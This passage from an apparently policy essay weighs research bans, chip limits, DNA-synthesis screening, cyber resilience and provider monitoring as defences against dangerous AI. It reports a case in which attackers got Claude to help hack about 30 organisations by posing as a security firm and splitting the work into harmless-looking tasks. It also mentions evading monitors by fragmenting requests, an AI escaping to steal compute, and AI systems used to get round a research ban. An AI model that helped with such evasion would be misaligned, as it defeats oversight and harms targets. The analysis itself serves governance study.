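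Breakthroughs are closer to Bostrom's case. A few people can make one, and a single leak can spread it. So a ban that slows ordinary progress by decades might still fail in its first year, and more interviews would reduce that risk only a little.

### Thousands of people instead of billions

Supporters of research restrictions can reply that very few people are able to do the relevant work. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors credited on models from six developers, found 2,708, and rounded up to 5,000 to allow for companies that do not publish names. They also estimated the larger groups around them:

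| Group | Rough number | Share of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to building leading models | Hundreds | Under 1 in 8 million |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | 1 in 114,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 1 in 800, if 10 million |

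Interviewing 5,000 people twice a year would take 40 interviews per working day, and interviewing everyone who attends the conferences would take 560. Two large governments could manage either, and even the larger workload is tiny compared with monitoring everyone alive.

It is hard to know which row of the table to use. The first two would probably cover the kind of research that leading companies do now. But Scher and colleagues concede that work on a different approach to AI "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware", and those researchers could come from the group in the bottom row. Barnett adds that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not open their classified programmes to foreign inspectors. The small numbers are therefore better evidence that surveillance could be limited than that it would work.

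Monitoring only a few people also does not make the surveillance lighter for them. The draft would let a researcher's home government oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. If the researcher worked on that government's secret project, one of its officials would hear the answers, so the anonymous reporting channels matter more than the interviews. Scientists of Chinese descent reported being afraid after the China Initiative, which suggests that questioning by officials would also deter people from lawful work near the boundary. That boundary would be hard to see because the technical body could redraw it.

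Paying researchers to do something else would be gentler. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Paying 5,000 AI researchers US$1 million a year each to leave the field would cost US$5 billion a year, which is small compared with what AI companies spend on chips. Researchers motivated by curiosity or conviction would not leave for money, but the payments would reduce the number of people with a grievance and a reason to hide.

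### Home computers

The draft avoids regulating home computers as far as possible. It calls for governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, or about three gaming cards. It does not require a register of those sales, partly because its drafters expect few chips to be left over once governments have found the clusters.

Governments would have reason to monitor home computers if thousands of them could train a dangerous model together over the internet. Barnett suggests that governments could then lower the cluster limit, ask intelligence agencies to uncover the operations, or have internet service providers look for suspicious traffic patterns. Providers would have to check every connection to find the suspicious ones. The world has about 1.5 billion fixed broadband lines, so software that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would flag 15,000 innocent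 households and offices. Competent operators might also be able to disguise their traffic.

The best argument for restricting research is that a ban covering thousands of specialists would keep governments from having to check everyone's computers a few years later. People who dislike both could reasonably decide that restricting the specialists is the lesser evil, provided the restrictions actually hold back the methods that would make those checks necessary.

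### What nuclear secrecy cost

The United States has controlled a whole field of knowledge before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons or fissile material is secret by default until the government clears it for publication. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because the rule applies even to an idea a private citizen works out alone. Scher and colleagues cite the act as a precedent and propose that a similar office decide which AI research is restricted.

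The born-secret rule soon led to censorship. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, although most of the material was already public. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article in which the journalist Howard Morland explained how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the constitutional protection of speech.

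Individual scientists have suffered more. In December 1999 prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, with 59 offences over copied files. He spent nine months in solitary confinement, then pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him for the government's handling of the case.

Nuclear secrecy did not prevent the most important leak. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its first weapon in 1949. Later leaks mattered less because control of fissile material made up for failures of secrecy. In AI, a leaked training method reduces the number of chips a group needs, so each leak also weakens the hardware control that would otherwise contain it. Secrecy about AI methods would therefore have to work better than nuclear secrecy did, and it would start from a worse position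 because private companies and universities already share most of the basic knowledge.

Encryption is probably a closer precedent, since private researchers worked on it in the open with ordinary computers. The American government treated strong encryption as a munition until 1996. By then, Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had been circulating around the world for five years.

### A pause short enough to leave researchers alone

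Governments could avoid most of this policing by restraining AI for a shorter time. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would be necessary to restrain AI for "more than a few months". That may be too cautious, depending on how far below the dangerous level governments set the compute limit. If a dangerous model needs ten times the permitted compute and that requirement falls threefold each year, the margin lasts about two years. If the requirement falls tenfold each year, the margin lasts one year. A hundredfold margin would last twice as long in either case.

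A pause of about a year therefore looks possible without any interviews, as long as the margin is at least tenfold. Nobody knows whether it is, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so a shorter estimate is also reasonable. Another problem is that companies would restart their large clusters after the pause with a year of new methods, and their next models could be a bigger step than any before.

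MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, because it expects the problem of making superintelligence safe to be very hard. Scher and colleagues allow that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. But if unrestricted research cut the compute needed threefold each year, the total reduction after five years would be 243-fold, and at tenfold each year it would be 100,000-fold. So a halt as long as MIRI thinks necessary would require the research restrictions, and someone who finds those unacceptable would have to argue for a much shorter pause or no halt.

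### When AI does the research

Interviews, employment records and secrecy rules are designed for research done by people, but AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can automate the work, and thinks developing such systems is one way governments could lose the option of restraint.

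The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that simply running those models did not obviously seem to advance the creation of superintelligence much. Models are far stronger now, so the same treaty signed today would let people use systems that could help them evade its research ban. To prevent that, inspectors would have to know what users ask the models to do, as well as whether chips are training or running a model, and many of those users would have nothing to do with AI research.

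Inspectors could at least do this in the large data centres. Clusters below the limit are harder to police. An owner could have hundreds of copies of an open-weight model search for better training methods and test each one in small runs, and no agency would know unless somebody reported it.

AI assistance also changes who counts as a researcher. If a model can supply most of the skill, some of the millions of people with basic knowledge of AI could do work that once required one of the 5,000, and a government that wanted to interview everyone capable of it would have to interview many more people. It could instead lower the cluster limit so that each unmonitored owner could run fewer copies. But that would subject university departments and small businesses to inspection and, if the limit kept falling, people who own a few good graphics cards.

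## What could replace chip controls without watching everyone?

Someone with a dangerous AI model still has to act on its advice. An attacker needs a virus's genetic material to make the virus, or an unrepaired flaw in a hospital's computers to shut them down. Governments can therefore control what attackers need or make targets harder to hurt. Better training methods steadily weaken chip limits but do not directly weaken these measures, although attackers with stronger models will be harder to stop.

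### Checking orders for DNA

Customers can send a DNA sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it to them. When scientists first built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, they spent US$300,000. The material now costs less than US$1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

Before shipping an order, the company uses software to compare it with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and confirms who the customer is. If the software finds a match, an employee asks what the DNA is for, then ships the order, refuses it or reports it. Comparing sequences costs almost nothing. Checking a customer used to cost about US$14, because someone had to read publication lists and sanctions lists by hand, but IFP cites a study in which AI assistance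 cut this to US$1.18 with no loss of accuracy.

IFP and its research partners compared DNA with more than 200 other points where someone might interrupt an attack, such as pipettes and safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Someone checking a DNA order might find part of the smallpox genome in it, but can't tell from an order for pipettes what they will be used for.

Synthetic DNA meets some of the five conditions for controlling an input and fails one badly. IFP considers it necessary for almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University disagrees, saying there are many ways to alter DNA without building it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a *China Science Daily* article that draws on a report in *Science*). Long, accurate DNA is hard to make at home. About 200 companies sell it in gene-length pieces, a third of them in China, a quarter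 in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. That is far more sellers than the chip industry has, but few enough to regulate, and the product is easy to tell apart from household goods.

DNA can't be tracked the way chips can, because a tube of it is tiny, emits nothing and can be copied in an ordinary biology laboratory. No inspector could keep a register of it, so control has to happen at the sale. Missing even one order might matter, whereas losing track of a few hundred chips would not.

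IFP nevertheless thinks that screening works if about 80 per cent of companies do it, as long as attackers can't tell which ones. In its model of a determined buyer, raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent achieved almost nothing, and the benefit rose quickly only after coverage passed 50 or 60 per cent. If 80 per cent of companies screen, each catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and an attacker chooses companies at random, one attempt fails 72 per cent of the time. If the police then stop the attacker, the chance of success is 28 per cent. If the company only refuses the order, and the attacker tries four more times, the chance rises to 81 per cent. Reporting and investigating suspicious orders therefore matter at least as much as the screening software.

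IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. The comparison is too hopeful about the attackers who matter most here, Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", because they do not fear arrest as car thieves do. But even an attacker who expects to die wants to finish the attack first, and an early report can prevent that.

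AI can also make screening software less effective. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins, only on a computer, and found that screening tools missed many of the new versions. The tools' developers then wrote patches that raised detection to about 97 per cent of the redesigns most likely to work. Screening tools will need more patches for as long as design tools improve.

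### The rules at the end of 2026

Nucleic acid synthesis screening was voluntary for most of its history. In April 2024 the Biden administration told laboratories with federal life-science funding to buy only from companies that said they screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter replacement. For well over a year, the health department's page on the 2024 rules, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said that agencies would revise or replace them.

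The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security group, welcomes its enforcement powers in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A laboratory that buys elsewhere can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

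It still covers only people who take federal research money, which a lone attacker is unlikely to do. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that he hopes it will lead companies to screen everyone, but he thinks the 50-letter minimum leaves room for evasion. Drew Endy of Stanford worries that NIST has a lot to do in little time without a guaranteed budget.

| Place | Position in late 2026 |
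|---|---|
| United States, federally funded laboratories | Must buy from approved suppliers, in full from October 2027 |
| United States, everyone else | No federal requirement; bipartisan bills in both chambers |
| European Union | Proposed law would bind all sellers, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
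| New Zealand | Bill to require screening, stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national requirement; some of the largest companies screen voluntarily |

Most of these entries come from *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40 per cent of the market, and foreign companies that want their business would have to follow American screening law too. Mehta and Hopkins think this might bring roughly half of the world's orders under the rules. IFP spoke to a German company that had already bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Reaching the 80 per cent target would also depend on Europe and China. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*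 notes that no country is obliged to adopt it.

Mandatory DNA synthesis screening is politically easier than chip controls. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter asking for it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Sellers that already screen have a commercial reason to support a mandate, since they now compete against companies that skip the checks.

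### Machines on the laboratory bench

Bostrom proposed leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. That would make it more like uranium, which has few enough holders for a state to supervise. He also proposed background checks in some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists, and he wanted inventors to consider carefully whether to improve synthesis machines at all.

The market is moving towards "benchtop" synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Several companies sell or are developing them. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) found that the machines then on sale could not make pieces longer than about 120 letters, which made assembling a whole viral genome very challenging. Professional forecasters expected a machine that could print 5,000 letters around September 2028, with a 50% chance that it would arrive between August 2027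 and May 2030. They expected it to cost about US$190,000 in 2030, when buyers would have only about 54 such machines worldwide. That is few enough to control if rules are in place before the machines go on sale.

The November policy tries to do this. A new machine sold to a funded laboratory must block any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised, so its jobs are screened as they would be at a supervised company. This preserves most of the benefit of Bostrom's proposal without banning the machines. Laboratories that keep their equipment off the internet for security can still comply, because a central server can screen the sequence and issue a digital permit, which somebody carries into the building on a hardware token. IFP reported in 2024 that the screening organisation SecureDNA had already built such a system.

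Gronvall points out that the policy applies to new machines and only encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. The permit is also the kind of lock that worried Doctorow and Brownsword, and unlike a chip's location check, it examines the work itself. But it restricts a specialised machine with a few hundred potential buyers, whereas a lock on every processor would affect nearly everyone who uses a computer. That restriction seems justified as protection against an engineered pandemic.

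### Making attacks do less damage

Screening will miss some orders, and an attacker may find a route that needs no order. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, assume that dangerous capabilities will spread. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. As more developers become able to build advanced AI, they argue, controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Societies can also avoid harmful uses, defend against them, or repair the damage afterwards. For an engineered virus, DNA screening is avoidance, clean indoor air is defence, and treating the sick is repair. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, and one of them, Heim, is a leading advocate of compute governance.

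Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes a similar position in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the d also stands for decentralised and democratic. Bostrom's differential technological development already favoured protective inventions over dangerous ones, and Buterin adds a preference for protection that people can use without submitting to a central authority. An air filter fits this description because it protects everyone in the room without collecting information about them.

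Defences against disease can be imperfect and still work. An outbreak grows while each infected person infects more than one other on average. If each infects three, and better ventilation and masks each halve transmission independently, the number falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. An air filter therefore only has to remove enough of the virus, whereas Bostrom's panopticon might have to catch every plotter. Filters work on any airborne virus, including new ones, but do little against diseases spread by insects or dirty water.

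Vaccines are far more specific and far slower. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the time from genome to authorisation to 100 days. An outbreak that doubles every five days would grow about a millionfold in 100 days. If masks and filters lengthened the doubling time to ten days, it would grow about a thousandfold, so cheap defences that slow an outbreak determine whether a vaccine arrives in time.

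At US$30 each, reusable respirators for everyone on Earth would cost US$240 billion, less than a quarter of Bostrom's estimate for one year of the panopticon. Governments would also have to distribute the masks in advance and persuade people to wear them, which COVID-19 showed to be difficult. DNA synthesis screening is cheaper. Citing analyses by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe, IFP reports that compulsory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, but says that fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on DNA synthesis security.

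Disease monitoring is weak too. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), uses COVID-19 as a stress test of existing monitoring systems and diagnoses their failures. Its title suggests that resilience could also deter attacks. Punishment doesn't deter people who want mass death, but some of them might give up if releasing a pathogen seemed likely to kill few people.

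### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Computer security is a test of resilience because attackers already have capable AI. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring. AI is thought to have played a part in many of the breaches.

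CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the British agency's view that the attacks it had seen used no new methods and were only faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency also thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Such practice typically includes installing updates promptly and requiring a second proof of identity at login. This is good evidence that ordinary defences still work against AI-assisted attackers.

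It is also evidence that many organisations don't use them, although security agencies have given much the same advice for years. And the agency could describe only the attacks it knew about. Attackers with cheap tools go for easy targets, so their record is weak evidence of what a skilled team with a stronger model could do to a well-defended one. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). Power and water companies often run old equipment they cannot update without stopping it.

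Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. They reported the flaws, and PHP's developers shipped emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026). Word had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

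Defenders found the flaws first, with the same kind of AI that attackers feared, so the episode supports the case for resilience. But publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. What follows depends on how quickly attackers can exploit it and how quickly site owners install the repair. If half of the remaining unrepaired sites update in each period, the share still exposed when the attackers are ready looks like this:

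| Attackers ready after | Half update each week | Half update each day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 25 per cent | Under 0.01 per cent |
| 3 days | 74 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 1 day | 91 per cent | 50 per cent |

AI that cuts attackers' preparation from two weeks to a day would nearly quadruple the number of exposed sites if owners kept updating at the old pace. Automatic updates therefore matter more than they used to, and governments can require them from manufacturers without monitoring any users. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require companies that sell connected products to provide security updates for them.

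### AI as the defender

In 2023, Heim and his interviewer Rob Wiblin discussed what would come after compute governance. They thought it might take a decade or two before people could train dangerous models on home computers. After that, the only lasting answer they saw was for governments and large companies to defend themselves with stronger AI of their own. Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that would watch everything on the internet and stop a dangerous model as soon as it began to act. The fighting would happen too fast for people to follow or take part in. Both found this more frightening than reassuring.

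Heim was less sure that it would come to that. He thought the defence might stay more manual, and that large institutions would keep a big advantage because the compute behind the leading systems was growing so quickly. He also wanted data centres to have an off switch, which operators do not want because they earn money by running without interruption. He expected operators to notice an escaped AI system that stole computing power, because it would displace paying customers' work.

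Defensive AI has had some success. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which ended in August 2025, the competitors' automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43. The average cost was about US$150 per task. The systems also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software.

In theory, defenders of software should eventually gain as AI improves. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with the same probability. An attacker benefits only from flaws that the defender has missed. If the probability is 10 per cent, there are about 9 of these (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). At 50 per cent there are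 25, and at 90 per cent there are 9 again. Autumn 2026 may fall near the middle of this range, where attackers have the most flaws to exploit. The argument assumes that owners install repairs. It also assumes a fixed stock of flaws, but companies keep writing new code, much of it with AI.

Defensive AI is an attractive replacement for mass surveillance only when it works on machines its user is entitled to inspect, as when a company uses it to look for flaws in its own software or intruders on its own network. To notice a dangerous project anywhere, Wiblin's sentinels would have to read what everyone did online. That would be another panopticon, even if nobody had to wear a necklace.

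Either form of defensive system could be dangerous because it acts so quickly. On 6 May 2010 automated traders helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's software stopped trading in a key futures contract for five seconds. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Defensive systems that can disconnect a hospital or attack a server will need similar pauses, and somebody has to decide what triggers them. Governments with much stronger AI than their citizens would also hold a good deal of power, whatever their stated purpose.

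### When attack is cheaper than defence

Critics of all these measures argue that some attacks will always cost less than the protection against them, or will succeed before the protection exists. Engineered diseases are the worst case. An attacker might spend a few thousand dollars, while stocking masks for the world would cost hundreds of billions. The attacker also chooses the time and place, and people cannot be made immune to a new disease as quickly as software can be patched.

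The cost ratio matters less when one defence protects against many attacks. The world can afford to spend US$240 billion, about 0.2 per cent of a year's output, on that kind of protection. The ratio becomes ruinous when every new attack needs a new defence, as with vaccines. Someone who released ten different viruses would force the world to develop ten vaccines. Money is therefore better spent first on masks and clean air, whose usefulness does not depend on the virus.

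Timing is the harder part of the objection. A disease that spreads for months before causing symptoms would infect millions of people before anyone put on a mask. Only defences that are always running, such as filtered air, would slow it, and refitting the world's offices, schools and homes would take many years. Bostrom writes that a period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes reasonably affordable, and that if no protection is possible the world stays vulnerable for good. He thinks defence against nuclear explosions may never be possible. Yet the world has lived with nuclear weapons partly because fissile material is hard to get, so a danger without a defence can still be managed if it has a chokepoint.

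The objection is weakest for software, where defenders can find and fix flaws before release and send the fix to millions of machines in a day. It is stronger for power stations and hospitals with old equipment, and strongest for a contagious disease that someone can make without buying anything traceable.

Chip controls could give people time to build defences, but how much depends on whether developers publish their models' weights. On the earlier estimates, one person with a graphics card would need about two to nine years to train a model with today's frontier capability, but open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by only six or seven months. Six months may be enough for a software company to repair its products, but it is almost useless for refitting buildings. For biology, then, limits on training give useful time only if governments also stop developers from publishing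 the weights of models that could help someone make a pandemic virus. IFP similarly treats DNA screening as a way to hold off attacks during the years it takes to deploy vaccines and protective equipment.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested that governments prepare a "soft pause" that could buy time at a critical moment by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips, though not consumer ones, would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would authorize all the industrial chips, so the bodies could stop all of them or none. This addresses one fear about chip locks, that someone could use them to shut down a single critic or competitor.

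But the pause would also stop the AI that was looking for software flaws and helping to design vaccines, and it would not affect models that people already run at home. It makes most sense before a dangerous capability exists, when governments can use the year to install defences that do not need AI. Without a plan for masks, ventilation and repairs, the world would be almost as exposed after the pause as before it.

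## If people must be monitored, how narrow can the monitoring be?

Clean air and respirators protect people without identifying the attacker, but DNA screening means checking customers and sometimes reporting them to the police. Almost any plan for surviving a Type-1 technology therefore includes some monitoring of people. Governments still have to decide how many people to monitor and how much of their lives the monitoring exposes.

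### From staff vetting to the panopticon

| Measure | People covered | What makes a human look | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting in a few laboratories | Thousands of employees | A job application, a periodic review or a colleague's report | Outsiders, and insiders who hide their intentions |
| Identity checks for the strongest AI models | People who ask for access | An application with something wrong in it | Borrowed or resold accounts, and other models |
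| Provider monitoring, with referral to police | Every user of the service | A conversation that software flags | Requests split into innocent-looking pieces, and models run elsewhere |
| Warrants | Named suspects | Evidence that persuades a judge | Anyone whom nobody suspects yet |
| Bulk collection | Most people with a phone | A search that matches a stored record | Plans that leave no record, or none that anyone searches for |
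| Bostrom's panopticon | Everyone | Software that flags what the wearer is doing | Acts that the software doesn't recognise |

The measures are ordered by how much each one exposes about a person, not by how many people it affects. American judges approve only a little over 2,000 wiretaps a year in criminal cases, while AI companies' software checks the requests of hundreds of millions of users. But a wiretap lets police hear everything a suspect says on the phone.

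Vetting makes sense when an attack requires access to a particular place, such as a laboratory that stores smallpox or an AI company's servers. Its weakness is that a dangerous insider can pass. The FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, a researcher the US Army trusted to work with anthrax, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself before he could be tried, and a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

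Police need a suspect to get a warrant, and they get one more often than people might expect with lone attackers. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert (2014) studied 119 lone terrorists and found that in about 64 per cent of cases, family or friends knew the person intended to do something. In those cases, police could have received a tip without any surveillance. In the other 36 per cent, there may have been nobody to tip them off, which is a serious gap if a single attacker can kill millions.

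Bulk collection has a poor record of finding these people. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American government watchdog, reviewed the National Security Agency's collection of domestic phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The finding shows that a government can gather records on nearly everyone for years and gain very little safety, though phone records contain limited information and a programme that collected richer data might do better.

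### What AI companies already do

The large AI companies monitor their users in roughly the same way. Software reads requests and answers, blocks some of them, and flags accounts that look dangerous. Employees review the flagged accounts and can warn or ban the user. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it sends conversations about harming others to a small team of reviewers, who may refer a case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring people who talked about harming themselves to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

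Companies also publish reports on the misuse they find. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm, and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and warning victims. The monitoring caught the operation, but only after the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets.

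Some companies now restrict their most dangerous capabilities to people they have checked. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who prove their identity do work that its safeguards might otherwise block. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations, mainly ones that build or maintain important software. Both companies have also offered vetted biologists exemptions from some of their filters.

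Identity checks help monitors as well as users, because a question about viral proteins is less suspicious from a known vaccine laboratory than from an anonymous account. They are less effective against someone who uses another person's access. Bloomberg reported in April that a few unauthorised people had been using Mythos through a contractor, and some of the autumn's cyberattackers used resold access.

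Referral to the police is well established for only one kind of material. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse images they discover, and OpenAI made about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025. For threats of violence, each company sets its own rule, which may lead it to report too many people or too few.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence. According to the Wall Street Journal, employees discussed telling the Canadian police, but the company decided it had no evidence of a credible and imminent plan. On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later said it had changed its criteria and would now refer such a case to the police. It also found that the killer had opened a second account after the ban.

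A lower threshold might have saved those lives, but it would also send the police to many harmless people. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If one in 100,000 wrote something alarming in a given week, reviewers would have 8,000 accounts to judge, including those of novelists, angry teenagers and people describing nightmares. A wrong flag can do serious harm. In 2022, The New York Times reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not give the account back.

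### Why provider monitoring ends at home

This already monitors individuals, and it works much like Bostrom's panopticon, in that software flags people and humans can then call the police. But it covers only what people type into one service, and they can stop using it. A private company also runs it, and the American constitution's limits on searches bind the government, so the company needs no warrant to read conversations on its own servers. No judge approves the criteria for flagging people, and a banned user has little chance of a proper appeal.

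The company sees a request only because its own computers answer it. Someone who runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on a private server sends Moonshot nothing, so Moonshot has no conversation to flag or account to ban. A developer could build a monitor into the software that runs the model, but the owner of the machine could remove it. To watch the use of downloaded models, a government would have to require monitoring software on the computer or a camera that can see the screen, like the one in the freedom tag.

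Open models trail the best closed ones at hacking by six or seven months, so provider monitoring is the main check on a new capability for about that long. After that, it mostly catches people who don't plan carefully. This is still useful because many violent people don't plan carefully, and the Tumbler Ridge killer used the best-known chatbot in the world. Monitoring is much weaker against a patient member of the apocalyptic residual, who has good reason to download an open model instead.

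### How to search without reading everything

A police officer who searches a bag for a bomb also sees the owner's medicines and letters, while a sniffer dog reveals only whether the bag contains explosives. In *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (2021), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses this example to argue that security does not always require giving up privacy. He reasons that if software can do the analysis, then in principle nobody needs to see the data in readable form.

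In 2010 the FBI was looking for two men who had robbed banks in several small American towns. It collected records of more than 150,000 numbers from phone masts near some of the banks and looked for a phone that had been near them on the days they were robbed. The search succeeded, but the FBI also learned where many innocent people had been. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum (2014) designed a way to do the same search without exposing those people.

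The investigators would first have to state one exact question, such as which phones were near every bank when it was robbed. A court would approve that question rather than the seizure of the records. The phone companies would encrypt their records before handing them over, so that no single agency could read them.

Several agencies would compute the answer together using secure multiparty computation. One version splits each secret number into random-looking pieces. Suppose two agencies have to add 7 and 5 without learning either number, keeping only the last two digits of every result. The owner of the 7 gives 61 to agency A and 46 to agency B, which add up to 107, or 07. The owner of the 5 gives them 88 and 17, which add up to 105, or 05. Agency A adds its pieces and gets 49, and agency B gets 63. Together these make 112, or 12, the correct sum. Each agency saw only random numbers. Multiplication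 requires extra messages between the agencies, but with addition and multiplication they can run any program.

The computation reveals only the answer, which in the bank case would be a handful of phone numbers, and the police could then seek a warrant for each owner. The data stay private as long as at least one agency refuses to pool its pieces with the others, so it makes sense to choose agencies that distrust one another, such as a police force, a court and a privacy regulator.

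Auditors also have to be able to check the agencies doing the monitoring, but an auditor who can see everything could abuse that access too. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the recursive oversight problem. Too little access is also a problem. Under British and French interception laws, oversight bodies could not inspect the raw data, according to *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues). With cryptography, each computation can produce a proof that the agencies ran the approved program on genuine records, and an auditor can check the proof without seeing the records. A log that nobody can secretly edit would show how many searches took place and how many people each one identified.

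Another arrangement keeps the data on its owner's device. *Safe crime detection* (Trask, 2017) proposes doing this by encrypting the detector with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. Trask built a prototype that recognised spam. An agency could send its encrypted detector to every phone, which would apply it to the messages stored there and return an encrypted verdict that only the agency could read.

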